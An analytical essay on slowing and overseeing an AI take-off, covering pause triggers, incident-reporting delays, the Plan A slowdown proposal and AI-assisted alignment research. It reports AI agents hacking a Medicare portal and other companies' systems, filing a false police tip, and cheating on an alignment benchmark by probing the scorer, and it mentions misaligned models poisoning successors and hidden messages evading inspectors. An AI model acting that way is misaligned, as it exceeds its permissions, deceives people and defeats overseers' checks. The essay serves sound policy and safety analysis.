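Fermi could control his reactor because a small share of its neutrons emerged late. An example from DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a US Department of Energy handbook, shows how much difference they make. Most neutrons lead to the next generation of neutrons within 0.00005 seconds, but 0.65% of them take about 12.5 seconds. The average generation time is therefore

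0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.0813 seconds

The late neutrons make the average time between generations about 1,600 times as long. If each generation is 0.1% larger than the last, the number of neutrons grows by about 1.2% a second and takes almost a minute to double. Without the late neutrons, it would grow nearly 500-million-fold in one second.

The late neutrons help only while the reaction depends on them. If the fast neutrons can sustain it alone, the reactor is "prompt critical", and operators have no time to react. They avoid this by keeping the growth from one generation to the next below 0.65%. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, notes that some research reactors deliberately become prompt critical in short pulses, but their fuel is designed to damp the reaction as it heats up, without anyone having to act.

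AI research also mixes fast steps with slow ones, such as major training runs. If progress can't keep accelerating without those runs, they will limit the pace even if everything else is almost instant, but they won't if the fast steps are enough by themselves. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon, which would make a take-off easier to steer.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Physics fixes the delay in a reactor, but an AI company can shorten its slow steps, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so. Yudkowsky also cautions that Fermi's reactor behaved predictably and that uranium doesn't resist control.

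So the reactor shows that people can control a very fast process if it has to wait for something slow, but it doesn't show that AI research has to wait. A compulsory safety review of each new model would create a wait, but only as long as somebody enforced it, whereas the delay in a reactor comes from physics.

### How long responses take now

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

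Emails and text messages released by the Australian government show how long each part of the response took:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI notifies the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| News reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The whole process took 92 days. In that time, a capability that doubled every four months would grow by about 70%, and one that doubled every month would grow eightfold.

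OpenAI accounts for 90% of the delay. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Faster decisions by ministers would have made little difference, although better detection by the government might have. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had also missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

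The government lost the nine days to ordinary delays. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, in a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, but the news did not reach the prime minister's office until that Saturday.

In a second, similar case in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm. But Fortune reported in October that it took two months for anyone to detect the incident and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

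Both incidents were minor, and companies would probably respond faster to an obvious emergency. Two cases are also too few to establish a typical delay. But the first signs of a take-off may look minor too, and the usual procedures will then determine how quickly anyone hears about them.

A reporting deadline would remove only part of this delay. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, and the 72 hours had started when OpenAI recorded it, the process would have taken 66 days instead of 92. Most of those 66 days would have passed before OpenAI knew that anything had happened.

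### Rehearsing a take-off

Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and cite exercises by Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project and RAND, a US research organisation. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, players take roles such as the US president, the head of an AI company or the AI systems themselves. The group ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*.

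Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), draws on 43 games over four years. They found that races tended to be destabilising and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. Players often reached international agreements, but these were difficult to maintain.

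These findings come from what the people who ran the games observed, not from a controlled comparison. The designers build in assumptions about how quickly AI improves and what the players can do, so the games can't show how fast a real take-off would be. Players also know that the game is about powerful AI, whereas real officials might spend weeks deciding whether anything unusual was happening. RAND's scenario covers only one kind of crisis, a surprise in computer security.

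Exercises could be much more useful for finding delays. An organiser could send a warning to the wrong mailbox early one morning, without telling anyone the exercise had begun, and measure how long it took to reach somebody who could act. Repeating the test after changing one thing, such as the contact list, would show whether the change saved time, and wouldn't depend on a forecast of how AI will develop.

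### Shortening the delay

Clark, in *Import AI 468*, compares AI development to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake and few gauges. Chan and colleagues propose three priorities for governments: finding out what is happening inside AI companies, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to it. In Clark's comparison, the first two would add more gauges and a brake. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) set out 23 more detailed measures in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

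Most of the Medicare delay came before the government knew about the breach, so faster detection is probably the best place to start. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers build reliable tools to detect AI agents that seriously misuse the company's compute. Such a tool could raise an alarm during an incident, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a later search.

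Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could place independent auditors inside some AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. An auditor who saw an alarm at the same time as the company could report it that day. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a great deal from this kind of access. But a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily, perhaps when the government most needs the information.

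Reports also need to reach the right person. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main centre for AI testing, to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, the power to place its own staff inside AI companies, and a budget of at least $84 million a year. IFP also notes that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose another incident, in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

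#### Deciding in advance

Governments can save more time by making some decisions in advance. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP found the word "pace" too vague and proposed a conditional version. The government and companies would first specify which automated research activities could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and compute to safety research, to society's defences or to getting existing AI into wider use.

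Under IFP's plan, however, crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider such a shift. This allows for judgement but keeps much of the delay. If officials take two months to decide, a capability that doubles every month will have quadrupled by then. A trigger saves the most time when the first response is automatic and only later ones need discussion.

For the first response, Chan and colleagues suggest working with AI companies and data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. This is much narrower than shutting down a data centre, because its other users, such as hospitals and businesses, could carry on. Operators need to know beforehand which workloads are AI research, who may order a pause and how to check that an order is genuine. They should also test the procedure, because an untested pause could fail when it is first needed.

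Another way to gain time is to limit how quickly a system can do harm. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies run some tests of automated research systems on isolated networks. If a system misbehaved there, people might have days to work out what was wrong, whereas a system with outside access could break into another organisation's computers within minutes.

#### Plans and AI help

Chan and colleagues want governments to keep emergency plans for several kinds of crisis, including a sudden loss of jobs, a conflict between states and a loss of control over AI. A plan can specify who is in charge, which experts to call and what legal powers are available, so that officials can spend the first day of a crisis responding to it.

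AI systems could help officials work faster too. A system that read incoming security reports could have flagged OpenAI's email within seconds, and others could check technical claims overnight or compare the likely effects of several responses. The benefit would be greatest in sorting and checking information. People would still need time to agree on what to do and good reason to trust the system's advice, especially if the emergency involved similar AI systems.

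Suppose these measures together let a monitoring tool find a problem in two days, an auditor report it in one, officials decide on a pause in three and a data centre carry it out in one. In those seven days, a capability that doubles every month would grow by about 17%, and one that doubles every week would double once. None of the steps requires anyone to think as fast as a machine, though these figures are invented and a cautious government might take longer.

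A government can't create all this in seven days, however. It would need laws, trained auditors and contracts with data centres, which could take months or years to put in place, so the short delay during a take-off depends on work done long before it. In March 2025, METR was already urging the US government to prepare interventions in AI development in case it needed them later.

### When a trigger misfires

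Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that fixed thresholds would almost certainly be in the wrong place, and one thought that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. If governments set the thresholds too low, they would hold back useful research, while thresholds set too high would be useless when people needed them.

Combining several warning signs makes errors less likely. Aircraft designers similarly fit three copies of a control system so that two working copies can outvote a faulty one. Suppose each of three indicators has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real take-off. If a pause requires at least two to agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to 2.8% and the chance of detection rises to about 90%.

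This works only if the indicators fail independently. Stein warns that a design error shared by every copy can make the whole arrangement fail. Similarly, if all three indicators rely on figures from one company, a mistake in those figures can make all three wrong. A regulator would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results, an auditor's observations and a data centre's own record of chip use.

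The choice of response can also reduce the harm from a false alarm. Under IFP's version of pacing, a company would put its chips and staff to other uses instead of leaving them idle. If the alarm turned out to be false, the company would have lost some progress in AI research but gained safety research or served more customers. Delaying useful discoveries would still do harm, but this kind of pacing is much easier to accept than an indefinite halt, so officials could set a lower threshold for acting.

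A trigger may also fail because people find it inconvenient and switch it off. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators planned to run an electrical test at reduced power. An operator's mistake let the power fall much lower than intended, to a level where the reactor was unstable, but the operators went ahead anyway. The rules prohibited sustained operation at that level, but no equipment enforced them. The operators twice disabled automatic shutdown circuits that could have interrupted their work. When the power began to climb, the control rods went in at full speed but were too slow to stop it. Stein argues that the automatic system would have had time to shut the reactor down if the operators had left it on.

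AI companies will face the same temptation when a trigger would stop an important project. A government could require someone outside the company to approve any override. This would slow the correction of false alarms, but losing a few days of research would do little harm compared with letting companies override the trigger themselves.

### When officials abuse the power to pause

Whoever can pause AI research can also decide who gets ahead. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows every company except its favourite. This would be easy to disguise as a safety measure, particularly if the evidence was secret. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought that enforcing red lines would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance, since someone has to find out what companies are doing with their computers.

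Refusing to create a power to pause particular AI workloads is also dangerous. IFP argues that if serious harm occurs and no careful measures are ready, frightened politicians may choose crude ones, such as a ban on AI data centres. A ban would give officials more control over the industry than a power to pause would, and it would stop useful work as well as dangerous work.

One sensible arrangement would make a pause easy to start and hard to extend. An official could order a seven-day pause immediately, as long as it applied to every company above the same threshold. A longer pause would need a court's approval and a public explanation. Seven days is about 2% of a company's research year, so a mistaken order would do limited harm. If a court had to approve the pause first and took two weeks, a capability that doubled every month would grow by 38% before the pause began.

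The law would also have to prevent an official from ordering one seven-day pause after another on the same evidence. It could give the power itself an expiry date, which would partly address Kapoor and Narayanan's worry that emergency controls become permanent. To limit surveillance, it could cover only the largest data centres and have operators report what type of work their chips were doing without revealing customers' data.

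Chan and colleagues suggest two checks on the government's own use of AI. Officials would buy AI tools that help the branches of government check one another, and citizens would get timely access to AI systems good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses. These safeguards would be useful against ordinary abuse but much weaker against leaders prepared to ignore the courts, so there is good reason to keep the power narrow from the start.

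Even a well-designed power applies only to the companies that a government can regulate. Officials may hesitate to use it, however clear the warning, if they expect rivals abroad to keep going.

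## Whether rival companies and states could keep to a slowdown

Two rivals can both want to slow down and still end up racing. The scores below are invented, and show how good each outcome is for a country that is deciding what to do:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

The two countries face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 3 points if both slow down and only 1 if both race. But whatever one country does, the other scores a point more by racing, so both race.

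If leaders think the winner of a race would probably lose control of its own AI systems, they may value racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down at only 2 points instead of 4. A country then does better to slow down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Verification, which means checking that a rival is keeping an agreement rather than trusting it, can help even if the scores stay the same. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 points. Cheating is worth 4 if inspectors miss it, but 1 if they catch it, because the other country then starts racing too. If they catch it with probability d, cheating is worth 4 − 3d points on average, so inspectors only have to catch more than a third of cheats to make cheating the worse choice. If a secret race could bring permanent dominance, worth 100 points, they would have to catch about 98%.

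### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a joint slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year scenario, but it describes what its authors recommend, not what they expect. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains the main steps in *Introducing Plan A*:

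1. The US and China take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design these and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can check that they go to licensed customers.
2. The two governments find the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records lead to many of the others.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.
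4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI under a ceiling that both countries raise together. People all over the world can use the results.
5. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant people. Companies keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, AI gets the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

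Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, told the legal publication Lawfare that there would be two kinds of data centre. Centres serving customers would stay private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. All work in the research centres would be published, so that outside scientists could look for unsafe methods or hidden biases.

The plan also relies on each country threatening the other's new chips. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy or switch off the other's new chips, and any new race would start with roughly as much compute as the world had before the deal.

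Life under this slowdown would still change faster than it ever has. In the scenario, US output grows by more than 80% a year from 2033, though 30% to 60% is more likely according to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*. Only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs by 2036 or 2037, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Plan A's authors give something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

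### What a hidden project could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which is based on public information, covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Governments could find much more with sales records and inspectors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. If those five declared all their chips, governments would have to find 95% of the rest to reach 98.5% overall.

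The rest includes the chips that are hardest to find. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The hidden Chinese project in Plan A has the equivalent of about 500,000, so smuggled chips alone might have been enough for it. Many of them may have worn out by 2030, but the estimate shows how many chips can escape existing controls.

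Even so, 500,000 is small compared with the roughly 200 million in the world by the start of 2029 in the scenario. In a discussion of Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan's defenders say a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

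This calculation depends heavily on how much a shortage of compute slows research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that research might go three times as slowly with a tenth of the compute, while Davidson, the Forethought researcher, cites a factor of five from the project's own estimates. With a thirtieth of the compute, a year's work would take about five years on the first figure and 11 on the second.

### Better algorithms

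Hidden projects could also catch up through better algorithms. If new ideas halved each year the compute needed for a given result, they would cancel out a thirtyfold compute disadvantage in about five years. Under Plan A, researchers would have to publish those ideas, so a hidden project could read them.

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argues that limits on giant data centres are not enough, because they expect researchers to find an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. They want governments to restrict who can learn about new methods, as the US did with military radar. Another replies that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about such an algorithm, both could use it secretly.

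The plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Regulators would ban the most dangerous methods, and publication of research would lead companies to invest less in ideas that their competitors could immediately copy. But Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that publication alone won't slow research enough and that most of the slowing has to come from regulators.

Regulators may find it difficult to slow algorithmic progress. A critic in the same discussion imagines an Indian company whose AI becomes subtly smarter after a change it describes too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. The US regulator has only 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that is harming fish. By the time the US regulator contacts its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. The critic doubts that governments could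 slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, but is much more confident that they could control chips and factories.

I find no good answer to this in the plan.

 Publication helps safety researchers and cheats alike, and nobody can count algorithms the way inspectors count chips.

### Why not go more slowly

Alexander gives several reasons for not making a slowdown much longer than a decade, even though extra time would help alignment research. The main one is that agreements between rivals decay. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

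Even a fairly stable agreement is unlikely to last for generations. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of surviving for ten years, 28% for 25 years and 8% for 50 years.

A long slowdown also gives hidden projects more time and everyone better technology. A system that needs a city-sized data centre today might eventually need only hardware like a university's, and inspectors could never find every such machine. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

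### Would both countries sign?

China might not think it needs a deal. In Plan A, its leaders agree to one partly because they are losing the AI race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, puts the American lead at about eight months but notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising power may not believe that being eight months behind in AI will decide its future. Kokotajlo's side replies that whoever is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the US would want one more.

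Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that good inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises but can't settle which promises are fair. Under the slowdown deal, China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington would be most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

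The two countries would also need a way to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American ones want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critical review asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The authors reply that they would welcome a better procedure, but that even this one improves on the current situation. The countries could partly solve the problem by agreeing beforehand that companies can't use a disputed method until a joint panel has tested it.

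Other critics worry about what governments would do with so much access to data centres. Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, argues that the inspection system is designed to catch countries that break the deal and would do little to prevent abuse by the state. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the US government can already see inside its data centres if it wants to, and that the plan would let the public and other countries see the research too. That reply is reasonable on research but weaker on private conversations, because the plan guarantees full privacy for only a tiny share of the world's AI use. Kokotajlo's side says the plan would still work if a much larger share were fully private.

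### Davidson's dry tinder

Davidson gave feedback on a draft of Plan A and later published his main concern in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Under the plan, software progress slows in about 2030, but the world keeps building chips. By 2033 it has about 100 times as much compute, and by 2040 about 10,000 times. If the deal collapses, all those chips could drive an intelligence explosion.

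The danger depends on how much faster research goes with more compute:

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | A one-year explosion would take, in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Kokotajlo's figure) | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times (Davidson's figure) | 15 days | 14 hours |

A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time no matter how much compute a company has. Ord made the same point about generation times, so 14 hours is hard to believe. But even a few weeks would leave little time to respond.

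The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent cheating, but Davidson doubts that it would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation. The cheating country might defend its data centres, or copy its best models elsewhere before an attack. Most importantly, the other country might decide not to carry out the threat.

If the US cheated and China responded by destroying American data centres, the US would destroy Chinese ones, and both economies would suffer enormously. China would also fall further behind. In the scenario, it has about half as much compute as the US in 2040, but after the destruction each country would have only the chips it had stored from before the deal, leaving China with a tenth as much as the US. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear attacks could, in this case, stop them from punishing a country that cheats.

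Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone could intervene.

Davidson also suggests that countries could stop building chips and allow slow progress in software. This would leave fewer chips to drive an intelligence explosion, and governments could switch to building chips later if they needed to. It would be much harder to build the chips first and then persuade countries to destroy them. The drawbacks are that software leaks to hidden projects more easily, and that smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software because it is easier to reverse. He is sympathetic to Plan A overall, although he worries that it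 would strengthen China if the deal failed.

### A treaty to stop

Some researchers would rather forbid superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They have drafted a full treaty that leads in stages to a complete ban. They accept that the ban would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, hurting investors, and running some risk of leaking secrets or helping authoritarian governments, but they think a race would be worse.

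MIRI's president, Soares, prefers a shutdown to Plan A because he expects people who use AI to work on alignment to reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway. But Zvi quotes him as saying that Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

The AI Futures Project takes a shutdown seriously but fears that it would eventually collapse and leave the world no better prepared. A commenter on its announcement suggests destroying many of the existing chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines. The commenter estimates that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, giving them time to negotiate another agreement. China's long effort to build its own advanced chipmaking machines suggests that rebuilding would be slow.

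One of the plan's authors replies that a hidden project would be more dangerous if everyone else had stopped. With 100,000 chips, it could then be far ahead, whereas under Plan A it would be far behind. The commenter thinks spies would probably find the project and that its chips would wear out. Both points are plausible, so the choice depends largely on whether one fears a hidden project more than a sudden race with thousands of times more compute.

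### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If a country seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try. Plan A includes a very similar threat to data centres. Hendrycks complained that it gave no credit for the idea, and its authors promised to add a footnote.

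This approach has the advantage that rivals don't have to trust each other or agree on a ceiling, but they do have to recognise when to act. The critical review of Plan A points out that no instrument can detect the start of an intelligence explosion the way radar can detect a missile launch. Countries would have to rely on experts who often disagree. A warning system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

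Countries may also be reluctant to attack. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that some Americans seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but the US never started one. The commenter expects quiet interference instead, too minor to provoke retaliation. Such interference might slow a project without stopping it, and could make its owner more secretive. Sabotage may be useful as a last resort, but it gives rivals no agreed way to continue development safely.

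### What inspectors can check

Every joint slowdown needs inspectors to answer two questions: whether declared data centres are following the rules, and whether anyone has undeclared ones. They have better tools for finding large sites than for seeing what happens inside:

| Method | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and building permits | Where large data centres are and roughly how powerful they are | In use |
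| Chip sales records | Who first bought the chips | Available, but smuggling leaves gaps |
| Monitoring devices and auditors | Whether a data centre is training a forbidden model | One or two years away, by the AI Futures Project's estimate |
| Kits that limit connections between chips | That a data centre can serve customers but not train efficiently | To be built |
| Chips that need a rival's permission to run | That the rival can switch them off | Proposed |
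| Reliable lie detectors | Whether officials know of a hidden project | Speculative |

Epoch AI already uses images and permits to estimate the power, compute and cost of the largest AI data centres. Such checks are useful because companies' statements can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies. But images of a data centre don't show whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

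The missing devices probably wouldn't be expensive. According to 80,000 Hours, the first ones would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Making them work against a government that is trying to fool them is harder. For example, researchers could hide messages about forbidden work inside innocent-looking data, and nobody has measured how much they could conceal.

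### The record of 2026

Companies and governments have given mixed signals this year. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organisers of a public statement cited this in November when they called it "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic now offers to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. Given the scores at the start of this section, one would expect this shift from a company that fears slowing alone, and it suggests that voluntary promises are a weak basis for a slowdown.

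Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research, but a promise to delay products is much closer to what competition law is meant to prevent.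 A government could avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown itself.

The US government has shown that it is willing to restrict compute, at least for China. Since 19 November, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centres entirely. This is good evidence that control over chips can slow AI development. The restrictions might make China more interested in a deal, or convince its leaders that the US only wants to hold them back.

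A deal would need President Trump's support too. Early in November, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported. A joint slowdown could meet that condition. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. That position is hard to reconcile with allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

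There are also some encouraging signs. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the July petition in which their employees asked for ways to pace AI research. Plan A begins with an international deal, but he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so he expects American rules to slow them down too.

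### Tests of a slowdown

Tests could settle some of the uncertainty before anyone signs a treaty. A government could hide 200 small groups of chips around its own country and ask inspectors to find them. Finding 197 would match the 98.5% in Plan A, although a hostile government would probably hide its chips better. Another team could try to train a forbidden model in a monitored data centre, which would show how often inspectors noticed and how long they took. If they usually needed a week, a deal that depended on stopping cheating within days wouldn't be safe.

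A domestic rule would test whether companies comply when it costs them money. One proposal would require AI companies to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. If auditors could confirm that companies had followed this rule for a year while foreign rivals were catching up, that would be much better evidence that they could keep to a slowdown than a promise to slow down under the right conditions.

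Between countries, the most informative test would be a small agreement that came under strain. The US and China could each begin by letting the other inspect one research data centre. If the inspections continued through a change of US president, a serious quarrel over Taiwan and a period when one side was clearly ahead, that would be good reason to think a larger agreement could last.

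## Whether oversight can keep up with the systems it watches

Even if rivals slowed down together, they would have to use the extra time well. Under Plan A, companies would spend much of it having AI systems work on alignment, and most other ideas for steering a take-off also rely on AI labour. That labour is useful only if somebody can tell good safety research from bad.

Suppose a company had the equivalent of 200,000 AI safety researchers, and each produced one result a week that took a person a day to check. Checking everything would take 40,000 people. A company with a few thousand staff would have to check a small sample, let other AI systems do the checking, or take the results on trust.

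### Two loops

If each generation of AI helps make the next one safer and easier to understand, people can safely give AI more of the work. But small flaws could also pass from each generation to its successors, and people would notice fewer of them as the systems became harder to understand. According to Chan and colleagues, this could start as people do less of the research, because they have fewer chances to spot problems and may lose the expertise to recognise them. Misaligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors, for example through the training data they write.

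Whether oversight improves or weakens from one generation of AI to the next matters more than how good it is today. Suppose the first generation has ten flaws, and checks find and fix 60% of them, leaving four. Each later generation inherits the remaining flaws and gains ten new ones. If the share that checks find rises by ten percentage points each generation, about one flaw is left in the fourth. If it falls by ten points each generation, 14 are left. These numbers are invented, and a single serious flaw could matter more than 14 minor ones.

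### AI systems as safety researchers

The Anthropic experiment in which AI agents outperformed two human researchers was about oversight. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weaker model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI that is smarter than people.

In the main task, the weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and the strong model learned from those judgements, including the wrong ones. The score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

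(strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.5 means the strong model reaches 70%. The two researchers scored 0.23 by adjusting four existing methods, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, scored 0.97.

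The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic sells, performance rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They tried only one method, in a simple form, so the result is weak evidence that such methods can't work at full scale.

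People also did some of the most important work. They chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack, and they caught the agents cheating. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, which made the weak model's judgements irrelevant. Other agents worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on but predicted none of these tricks.

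A second experiment gives more reason for optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten common problems, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem, and their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods that human safety researchers proposed. But the comparison favors the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods for each problem, while the people had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it.

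Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released version.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing the good loop, but the test was fairly easy. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate the weaker model was about seven weeks behind. Chen and colleagues also judged the result with the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to score better on. They did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

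### Whether good behaviour carries over

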